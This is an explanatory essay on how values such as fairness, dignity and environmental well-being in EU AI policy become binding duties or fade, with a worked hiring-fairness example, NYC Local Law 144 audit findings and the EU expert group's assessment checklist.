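# How abstract values in AI policy documents become requirements or drop out

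## Background: value words, policy documents and their legal force

AI policy documents are the guidelines, recommendations and laws in which public bodies set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Most of them name values such as dignity, fairness, transparency and trust. A value word alone gives an engineer or an inspector little to act on, so somebody has to operationalise it by turning it into something that a person or organisation can do, check or measure. Some values become legal duties this way, while others stay in a preamble or a voluntary code.

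Environmental well-being has mostly remained a matter of guidance. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, presented guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "societal and environmental well-being". According to the summary in the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be sustainable and should benefit future generations as well as living people. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance on the same requirement, outlines some of the work involved. Developers would examine how much energy training a system uses, choose less harmful options where they exist, and look at the whole supply chain.

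Five years later, the EU adopted a binding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Its preamble repeats the environmental principle and describes all seven principles as "non-binding". In the body of the law, Article 95 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires officials to help with the drafting of voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover environmental impact and energy-efficient design. Companies do not have to sign these codes. Separately, as the industry group SDI Alliance points out, the Commission must ask Europe's standards bodies for technical documents on reducing the energy that high-risk systems use.

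### The documents and whom they bind

How much a value word weighs depends first on the kind of document that contains it.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | The European Commission | Nobody. It proposes action and opens a debate. |
| Ethics guidelines | Expert groups, public bodies, companies | Nobody, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. |
| Intergovernmental recommendation | An international organisation such as the OECD | Nobody in law. Governments that endorse it make a political commitment. |
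| EU regulation: articles and annexes | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | Companies, citizens and member states, directly. |
| EU regulation: recitals | The same two institutions | Nobody directly. Courts use them to interpret the articles. |
| Harmonised technical standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody directly. A firm that follows it gets a legal presumption of compliance. |

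A European Commission white paper is meant to start a debate with the public, Parliament and the Council and lead to a political consensus, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI already contained much of the design of the later AI Act, including the idea that providers should check high-risk systems before selling them.

The ethics guidelines came a year earlier, when the Commission did not want a new law at all. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union’s AI Act*, gives two reasons. The EU's data protection law had only just taken effect, and nobody wished to call it outdated. Industry was also warning that regulation would push Europe further behind the United States and China. So the Commission asked for guidelines with which compliance was entirely voluntary. (Smuha knows this history from the inside, having been the expert group's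 coordinator.)

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income countries that compares national policies and drafts common approaches. Its founding convention allows member governments to adopt binding decisions or non-binding recommendations, and in 2019 they adopted the OECD AI Principles as a recommendation. A government that ignores the recommendation may face awkward questions from other governments, but it will not be fined.

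Recommendations and ethics guidelines are both soft law, which states or firms can endorse without taking on a legal obligation. Statutes can still borrow from soft law. The EU institutions disagreed for years about what should count as AI and, Smuha reports, eventually modelled their definition on the OECD's non-binding one. The EU definition now helps determine which companies the AI Act covers.

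The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly to companies and citizens in all 27 member states. A directive, another type of binding EU law, requires member states to pass their own laws within certain limits. The AI Act's articles contain its operative provisions, which create rights, duties or bans. Its annexes are also binding, but they are easier to update, so lawmakers put long lists there.

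The legal force of recitals, the numbered statements in the preamble, is less clear. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) compares them to formalised legislative history and calls them "vitally important", because the EU's Court of Justice interprets a legal text in light of its declared purpose. A value in a recital can therefore change how the court interprets an ambiguous article, but a recital alone creates no obligation that anyone could breach.

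Technical standards, by contrast, contain few value words but have a great deal of practical force. CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications) write them for the EU. All three are private organisations, though EU law governs them. A provider may prove compliance without following a harmonised standard, but following it is usually safer. Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft belly of technical standards.

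### How the EU makes a law

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power by treaty. For the AI Act, that power comes mainly from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns the internal market. The Act's first recital opens with the functioning of the market and then adds the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Smuha reads this as an order of priority. Whether or not that is fair to the drafters, the legal basis meant they had to fit dignity and democracy into a law about putting products on sale.

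The procedure starts when the Commission proposes a text. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, each work out a position. Negotiators from all three institutions then look for a compromise in closed meetings called trilogues. Finally, the Parliament and the Council both adopt the result.

The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. According to the chronology on europeansources.info, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, which Parliament approved in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

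Value words can gain or lose legal force at each step. The Council wanted to let providers judge whether a system on the high-risk list actually posed a high risk, and Parliament accepted this. Parliament in turn asked for remedies for affected people and compulsory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. It also added references to democracy and the rule of law, which Smuha dismisses as "little more than rhetorical flourishes" because the underlying product-safety design had not changed.

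The Act can also change after adoption. In 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify it, and the proposal moved quickly through the same procedure. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026, the Council's representative promised in May to accept a provisional agreement, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026.

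### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI by the risk of its use, and the obligations grow with the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Smuha counts five, because general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own rules. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but it mainly concerns high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. Others are stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists in eight fields, including recruitment, education, policing and access to public benefits. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it professionally. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity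 assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements and which the provider often carries out itself. Systems below the high-risk level face some transparency duties and otherwise only voluntary codes. The Act does not cover military and national security uses. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI moved their start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

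### Five things that can happen to a value

Between the first guideline and the law in force, a value can meet one of five fates.

- It becomes a duty. In 2026 lawmakers invoked human dignity when they banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
- Lawmakers delegate it to another body. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and the standards bodies work out the technical detail.
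- Exceptions narrow it. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for certain victims, to avert certain threats or to find suspects of listed serious crimes.
- Lawmakers demote it, which means that they move it from binding to non-binding text. The 2024 Act provided for a compulsory template for plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale; since 2026 the Commission need only publish guidance with a voluntary one.
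- Drafters delete it. The expert group had recommended a precautionary approach to unacceptable harms, and the Commission's 2020 White Paper left it out.

The categories are slightly imprecise. Environmental well-being was demoted only in a loose sense, since the 2019 guidelines were never binding. It lost its equal standing with safety, privacy and the other requirements for which lawmakers wrote binding articles. It was also partly delegated, because the standards bodies have some work to do on energy use. Deletion can be temporary too. The White Paper had only two classes of system, high-risk and the rest, but a year later the Commission's proposal included a class of unacceptable risks after all, with bans.

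Legislators can also weaken a duty without adding an exception. The 2024 Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the Digital Omnibus, they must "take measures to support" the development of this understanding, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 4 still has "AI literacy" in its heading and still imposes a legal duty, but inspectors who check that a company took measures now have much less reason to check whether those measures worked.

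### Why drafters choose vague words

Drafters have respectable reasons to write "dignity" or "fairness" and leave the definition for later, although bad faith may explain some cases.

Vague wording lets people who disagree sign the same sentence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members, about half of them from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) carried a notice that the group had produced it "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". The members could therefore all support human oversight while holding different views on what a company would have to do about it. A text that settled those points might have had far fewer supporters, or never have appeared.

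National differences also push legislation toward vague wording. The AI Act gives certain powers to national bodies that "supervise or enforce" fundamental rights, without naming them. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the wording is vague because such bodies vary from one member state to the next. The vagueness did little harm here because the Act also requires each government to identify its own bodies, and most have done so.

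The other reason is that drafters cannot foresee every case. The Commission originally wanted a broad definition of AI with an annex listing the techniques that the law would cover. The legislators replaced the list with a general definition, which according to recital 12 should leave room for "rapid technological developments". The technology changed even during the negotiations. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models to a law built around systems with a specific purpose.

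Intimate deepfakes show the limits of both broad and precise drafting. The recitals of the 2024 Act mentioned human dignity, a term broad enough to cover an app that undresses people in photographs, but this did not amount to a prohibition. None of the precise bans in Article 5 expressly dealt with such apps either, so lawmakers had to add a ban, which the Digital Omnibus set to start on 2 December 2026.

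Precision also has a democratic advantage. Kaminski and Selbst argue that with a ban, public lawmakers decide what is off limits and leave little for agencies, courts or private standards bodies to interpret. An open-ended word leaves the decision to whoever has to apply it, which under the AI Act is very often the provider. Smuha's main objection to the law is that it delegates critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

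Even so, it is hard to keep vague words out of a specific rule. The 2026 ban also covers general image generators that were never meant for intimate pictures, if such pictures are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital gives examples, such as filters and training a model to refuse, but the provider still has to make the first judgement about what is adequate for a particular system.

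## The steps from a value to a measurable requirement, with fairness in hiring as the example

A provider who must judge whether a safeguard is "adequate" needs a way to turn that word into something an engineer can build and an inspector can check. Ibo van de Poel, an ethicist of technology at Delft University of Technology, works on this problem as part of "design for values", which means taking moral values into account while designing a product. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) presents a tool for this called the values hierarchy.

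### Value, norm, design requirement

The hierarchy has three levels. Values, at the top, are the most general statements of what is morally worth pursuing. Norms, in the middle, state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Design requirements, at the bottom, are specific enough to implement.

*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture by van de Poel, includes one of his examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare. One norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space, and one requirement under that norm is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. The hierarchy also works from the bottom up, so anyone puzzled by a requirement in a specification can keep asking what it is for until they reach a value or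 find that there is none.

Someone in the audience pointed out to van de Poel that even if a cage maker provides exactly 450 square centimetres, a person who cares about animal welfare can still think that nobody should build the cage. Van de Poel agreed that what to design is a moral question, but said that his approach does not cover it.

Each step down the hierarchy needs its own argument. Before writing any norm, designers have to decide what the value means, which van de Poel calls conceptualisation. Privacy can mean secrecy, control over one's own data, or respect for the expectations of a setting (patients expect their doctor, but not their employer, to see their medical records). In a health app, secrecy requires collecting as little data as possible, while control requires a screen where users decide who sees what. To respect the expectations of the setting, designers must establish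 the rules for sharing data beforehand and build them in. The Institute fairly criticises the usual picture of the hierarchy for having no separate level for this decision.

The rest is specification, which depends on the context. Designers have to show that each norm is an appropriate response to the value and that the norms together are enough to satisfy it. Then they have to justify the number they choose for the requirement. For hiring software, the whole chain might look like this.

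| Level | In hiring software | What needs an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Why it matters here, and how it weighs against speed or cost |
| Conception | Men and women have an equal chance | Why this meaning and not another, such as equal treatment of similar individuals |
| Norm | The software must not put either sex at a disadvantage | Whether this is an appropriate response to the value, and enough of one |
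| Design requirement | The lower selection rate is at least 80% of the higher one | Why selection rates, why 80%, and at which stage of hiring |
| Measurement | A calculation from last year's applicant records | Whether the records and the formula capture what the norm meant |

Two managers can accept the same value and the same norm and still disagree about the 80% requirement. Van de Poel therefore also suggests using the hierarchy to find the level at which people disagree.

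Values can also conflict. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety features such as airbags. Designers can try to measure both values on a common scale, find a different but still adequate way to specify one of them, or invent something that avoids the conflict. They can also set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets all the minimums. The 80% in the table is such a minimum, since it allows a small gap between men and women.

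*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) sketches how a team might record such requirements for a platform that screens job applications. It turns explainability into a requirement that every decision of the model come with an explanation in plain language. It lists fairness as a concern for the data scientists, but none of its sample requirements deals with it. The proposal is short and the samples are only illustrations. Still, explainability is easier to turn into a requirement, because anyone can see whether an explanation is there, while fairness first needs a measure.

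### From requirement to measurement

Nobody can directly observe fairness, intelligence or social class. Social scientists call these constructs and infer them from what they can observe, using a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the construct relates to the observations. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, bring this approach to computer science and argue that many of the harms people attribute to automated systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the data that stand in for it.

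The mismatch can come from something as mundane as the timing of paydays. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a rolling one-month period. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and so would get a smaller benefit.

A less visible case comes from American healthcare, where software selected patients for extra support by predicting how much their care would cost. This approach relied on the assumption that the people who need the most care cost the most, but cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had cost the system far less than white patients with comparable needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients selected by one such model.

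A measure should first be reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

A reliable measure can still capture the wrong thing, so it also needs construct validity, which is how well it captures the concept it is meant to represent. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and each can be turned into a question about the impact ratio, the usual statistic for bias in hiring. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

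- **Face validity.** Do the results look plausible? A ratio of 0.1 for women at a firm that mostly hires women suggests a mistake in the data.
- **Content validity.** Does the measure cover the whole concept? The ratio contains no information about whether rejected applicants got a reason or could appeal.
- **Convergent validity.** Does it agree with other, established measures of the same thing? Agreement is poor comfort if they share a flaw. Two crime-prediction tools that both treat arrests as crimes will tend to agree with each other.
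- **Discriminant validity.** Does it pick up something else by accident? The healthcare software picked up access to doctors. An impact ratio may pick up who happened to apply.
- **Predictive validity.** Does it predict related facts that did not go into the calculation? One would expect a firm with a low ratio to have turned away more good candidates from the group in question.
- **Hypothesis validity.** Do the results support what researchers have good reason to believe about the concept? If an employer drops a criterion that shut women out for no good reason, the measure should improve.
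- **Consequential validity.** What happens once people use it? When American school districts tied teachers' jobs to test scores, teachers began to teach to the test.

Researchers have since applied these tests to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses them to examine language models that act as judges. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree and has to rest on critical reasoning, so the tests cannot certify that a measurement is valid. But a regulator must eventually say yes or no, so someone has to make a further judgement, not shown in the final number, about how much validity is enough.

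### One hiring round and two verdicts

Suppose an employer uses software to choose among 300 applicants. Everyone agrees on who is qualified, and the employer hires only qualified applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 35 |
| Hires | 80 | 28 |
| Hires as a share of all applicants | 40% | 28% |
| Hires as a share of qualified applicants | 80% | 80% |

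The software fails when judged by selection rates. The impact ratio for women is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a disparate impact, meaning that a process disadvantages a group, whether or not anybody intended it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that, despite its name, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, and the employer may still be able to justify the gap, for instance by showing that its criteria are relevant to the job.

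The software passes if fairness is measured by error rates. It rejects 20% of the qualified men and 20% of the qualified women, and it accepts no unqualified applicants of either sex. Computer scientists call this measure error-rate balance, or equalised odds.

If an employer hires only qualified people, a group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are qualified, multiplied by the share of those qualified applicants the employer hires. That gives 0.50 × 0.80 for the men and 0.35 × 0.80 for the women. The 0.80 cancels out in the impact ratio, which leaves 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. The whole gap comes from the difference between the shares of male and female applicants who are qualified.

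The employer could reach 0.8 by hiring four more of the qualified women. It would then have hired 91% of the qualified women and 80% of the qualified men, and the men could complain about unequal error rates. The employer could also reach 0.8 by hiring ten fewer men, in which case it would have hired 70% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women.

Software can also pass the four-fifths rule by making more mistakes. Suppose it also lets through a fifth of the unqualified applicants, 20 men and 13 women. The employer now hires 100 of 200 men and 41 of 100 women, so the selection rates are 50% and 41% and the impact ratio rises to 0.82. Error-rate balance still holds because the mistakes are equally common in both groups. But 80% of the selected men are qualified, compared with only 68% of the selected women, so a manager who knows this has a reason to trust the software less when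 it selects a woman.

That last property, whether a positive result means the same thing for each group, has the name predictive parity, and it was at the centre of the best-known dispute about fair algorithms. COMPAS is software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Julia Angwin and other journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, answered that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both. Both statements were about the same software. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot have error-rate balance and predictive parity together when the groups reoffend at different rates. (The first version of the hiring example escapes the conflict only because the employer hires nobody unqualified.)

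Jacobs and Wallach conclude that these disputes are about values, even though they are expressed in mathematics. Someone who prefers to compare selection rates may think that women's lower qualification rate results from earlier disadvantage, and that employers should not simply pass that disadvantage on. Someone who prefers to compare error rates may hold an employer responsible only for its own mistakes, not for anything that happened before the application arrived. Others may think neither standard is enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues argued that a system can treat groups equally and still harm individuals within them. The seven qualified women whom the software rejected were still harmed, even though it rejected men at the same rate. More data would not settle which of these views is right. If the choice between them appears only as a formula, the applicants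 it affects are the people least likely to notice that anyone made a choice.

Even the agreed count of qualified applicants depends on how the employer measures qualification. If the employer counts only applicants with unbroken careers, but 15 other women could do the job just as well, then 50 women were qualified and the employer hired 28 of them, or 56%, compared with 80% of the qualified men. The same hiring decisions now fail the error-rate test.

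### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City chose selection rates as its measure of fairness in hiring. Its Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021 and in effect since July 2023 after two delays, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. It covers "automated employment decision tools", software that helps employers screen job applicants or staff for promotion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

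The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer in the example would have had to publish its ratio of 0.70 but not the two figures of 80%, because the audit measures only disparate impact.

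After publication, the employer has no further duty under this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The employer may report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its guidance that employers need not take "any specific actions based on the results".

As Wright and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning, publicity was supposed to make hiring tools fairer. Job seekers would avoid biased tools, employers would buy fairer ones, and the risk of action by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would deter misconduct. But the law requires the same calculation that a federal investigator would make, and in 2024 no federal body had promised leniency to employers who published it. An employer with a low ratio therefore had to choose between a city fine of at most $1,500 per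 violation per day and giving evidence to anyone who might want to sue, and its lawyers might well have preferred the fine.

Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary and blunt one. A minimum would give inspectors something to enforce, but it would also encourage employers to aim for the number, and the hiring example shows that a tool can get over 0.8 by becoming less accurate. According to a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Illinois's amended Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. This prohibition is closer to the value of fairness than a minimum ratio is, but courts and officials still have to work out what counts as discriminatory.

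New York's employers also have considerable influence over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human ones. If a firm gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview 60%, the law doesn't apply, provided that the score never overrules the interviewer. If the firm instead divides the 60% equally between the interview and references, the law applies because the score now has the greatest weight. The software and any bias in it are the same in both cases, but the law requires an audit only in the second. Applicants have no practical way to find out the weights.

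### What the students found

To see what employers did with this freedom, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents on the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched each website for up to half an hour, as if they were applying for a job. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed something, which turned up two more audits.

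Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, there were 14 reports and 12 notices.

The study does not show that the 95% of employers without a report broke the law. Such an employer may not use software the law covers, or may have decided that its use falls outside the definition. It may be waiting for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be hiding it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One firm published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not really covered.

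The sample consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

Of the 386 ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. If those ratios were typical, hiring software in New York would hardly ever fail the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail it, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One New York employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, though, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge, it does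 not prove that they are.

The department's rules allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups can mislead. Employers omitted a fifth of the ratios in the reports for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. The rule is statistically sound, but the groups left out are often those that employers hire least, and the law then provides no information about them.

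One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, which suggests that the audit requirement had some effect. No one knows whether the change made the company's hiring fairer, because no law requires an audit of the human recruiters who took over.

### Who checked the checks

The law depended on complaints from the start, and a candidate who has never seen a notice is unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

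The department had examined the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 information line with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post, puts the number of test calls at only twelve and reports that the department received two complaints in two years. According to DLA Piper, the department's staff had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office before deciding whether a company had broken the rules.

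These findings change how to read the students' results. Because the employer has discretion, an outsider cannot identify a violation from a missing report. But that discretion does not explain why the department overlooked apparent defects in reports it had, and a clearer definition of the software would not have prevented that oversight.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It also seems to be taking a tougher approach generally. In November the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief reported in October, in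 *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, that Levine has also made enforcing existing laws central to the city's approach to AI.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, but it does not add a pass mark to Local Law 144. The Washington Legal Foundation's briefing still described that 2021 law as in effect in August 2026.

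### Can procedures protect what numbers cannot?

Some people would object to the whole exercise even if enforcement improved, because they think some values cannot be reduced to a measure and that trying to do so replaces the value with something else. Jacobs and Wallach supply much of the material for this objection. They observe that computer scientists like measures that compare groups because these can be calculated within a single system, without considering the society around it. For the same reason, such measures leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers have meant by fairness, including just procedures and the repair of past injustice. The philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes four understandings of equal opportunity, and Jacobs and Wallach think these measures could capture one or two at most. Dignity, whose loss many people think no amount of other benefits can offset,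 is even harder to capture this way.

A partial measure of fairness may be worse than none if people take it for a complete one. An employer may buy a system labelled "fair" without asking further questions. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) try to guard against this in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, which proposes a common vocabulary for linking the functions of an AI system to legal norms. They want developers to use the vocabulary to understand a system, and warn against treating the result as a "stamp of approval".

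The usual reply is that procedures can protect a value without measuring it. An employer can explain a rejection, let the applicant correct mistakes in the file, and have someone with authority review the case. None of this requires agreement on a formula for fairness. The American teachers who lost their jobs over unreliable scores often had no way to contest the decision, and a right of appeal might have helped them sooner than a better statistic. Procedures can also help earlier, when people choose the requirements. Van de Poel recommends deliberation among the people a technology affects, who may agree on requirements even while they disagree about the underlying values.

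The reply has merit, but procedures have weaknesses too. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful participants and neglect people who are less visible. Whoever runs a procedure can also reduce it to a formality. The AI Act has a similar problem, because providers often carry out the conformity assessment of their own systems.

Local Law 144 includes a procedure of this kind alongside its ratio. The notice must tell candidates that they can request another selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability. Wright and colleagues found that students often gave up looking for a notice after clicking through 17 pages on average, and that the audit reports explained too little for an applicant to make an informed choice. Like the ratio, a notice is easy to count but shows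 little about whether candidates are protected. To find that out, an inspector would have to ask what happened to the candidates who requested a human reviewer.

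## How the EU expert group turned rights into a checklist

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence was an early and prominent user of van de Poel's method, and credited him in a footnote to its draft guidelines of December 2018. The group tried to do for AI in general what he illustrates with hen cages, starting from something almost everyone accepts and working down to questions a project team can answer.

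The Commission set up the group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and then to advise the EU and its member states on policy and investment. Lists of AI principles were already multiplying. Smuha recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group wanted to produce more than another list, because a firm could endorse one as "an empty PR-exercise" and change nothing.

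### Fifty-two members, nine months

The Commission chose 52 experts after an open call. In *AI at the service of society*, slides for a panel in March 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Metzinger was a member, and by his count one of only four philosophers. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry, exactly half, because they included its lobbying associations. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a seat in the group, complained in *Algorithmic accountability* of a business majority, a slight exaggeration since neither count gives business more than half the seats.

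Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP in effect had three seats. One belonged to an employee, one to the lobby group DigitalEurope, and one to the expert group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. No academic specialist in data protection had a seat. According to Smuha, the Commission invited companies because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, which were voluntary.

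The group had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it. Smuha points out that a Commission group on digital change in the labour market also had nine months, but only nine members.

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft in a six-week consultation. The group could do little with complaints about tone, since some found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic, but it could act where critics agreed. Many thought the draft blurred law and ethics, as if respect for fundamental rights were optional. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the final version made "lawful" a separate component of trustworthy AI, next to "ethical" and "robust". Commenters also asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs.

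### From Charter rights to seven requirements

The group started from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. For the draft, it selected five families of rights: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality and non-discrimination; and citizens' rights, such as access to public documents. Its worked example began with dignity, which means that people have value whatever they look like or do for work. If they have value, they should be free to make choices about their own lives. This leads to the ethical principle of autonomy. To choose freely they need information, so the next step is informed consent.

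Each step is plausible, but others would have been too. Someone who starts from dignity could equally conclude that certain ways of treating people are wrong even if they consent. The group conceded that the relationship between rights, principles and values is less orderly than in its diagram.

The principles in the draft also came from an academic project called AI4People, which had sorted several existing lists under four headings from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added a fifth, explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to understand an AI system and hold someone responsible for it. The expert group adopted all five principles and credited the project with having justified them. The Charter gave the principles a legal foundation, but the group did not derive them from it.

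The final guidelines of April 2019 have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group dropped "do good"; Smuha reports that its inclusion was among the most disputed points. The group also cut the draft's ten requirements to seven. The two lists match up roughly as follows.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Human oversight; respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
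| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No equivalent | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The group mostly merged requirements from its draft. The exception was societal and environmental well-being, which it made a separate requirement. In the draft, the group had referred to the environment in several places, including its explanations of "do good" and "do no harm", but had not given it a requirement of its own. Only a few years after the group made this change, lawmakers left the value to voluntary codes.

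The titles leave out much of the detail. Accountability, for instance, covers audits, the reporting of negative effects, the handling of trade-offs and redress for people a system has harmed, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. Each of these still needs an argument of the kind van de Poel describes before anyone can build or inspect it, and the group responded to that need with a list of questions.

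### What a "yes" establishes

The requirement for human agency and oversight, for example, derives from individual freedom through the principle of autonomy. In its draft checklist, the group asked whether there was a process for human control at each stage, whether a self-learning system had a "stop button", and who in the organisation was responsible for verifying that people remained in charge.

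Suppose a city welfare office uses software to select benefit claims for fraud investigations, and the office answers "yes" to the checklist's question about a stop button. That answer shows only that somebody can switch the software off. The caseworkers may not be allowed to do so, or may not notice a mistake in time, and a stop button doesn't help a claimant whose payments have already stopped. It is harder to give an empty answer to the question about responsibility, because the office has to name someone.

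The group published its revised list, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces some of the questions. An organisation begins with its system's effect on fundamental rights. One question is whether the system respects freedom of expression and information, or freedom of assembly and association. A "yes" is only the organisation's own opinion. The follow-up is whether the organisation has processes to test for, monitor, address and rectify possible infringements. A "yes" to this is easier to check, because an outsider could ask to see the processes, but they may still be poor. Neither answer shows what the organisation would count as an infringement.

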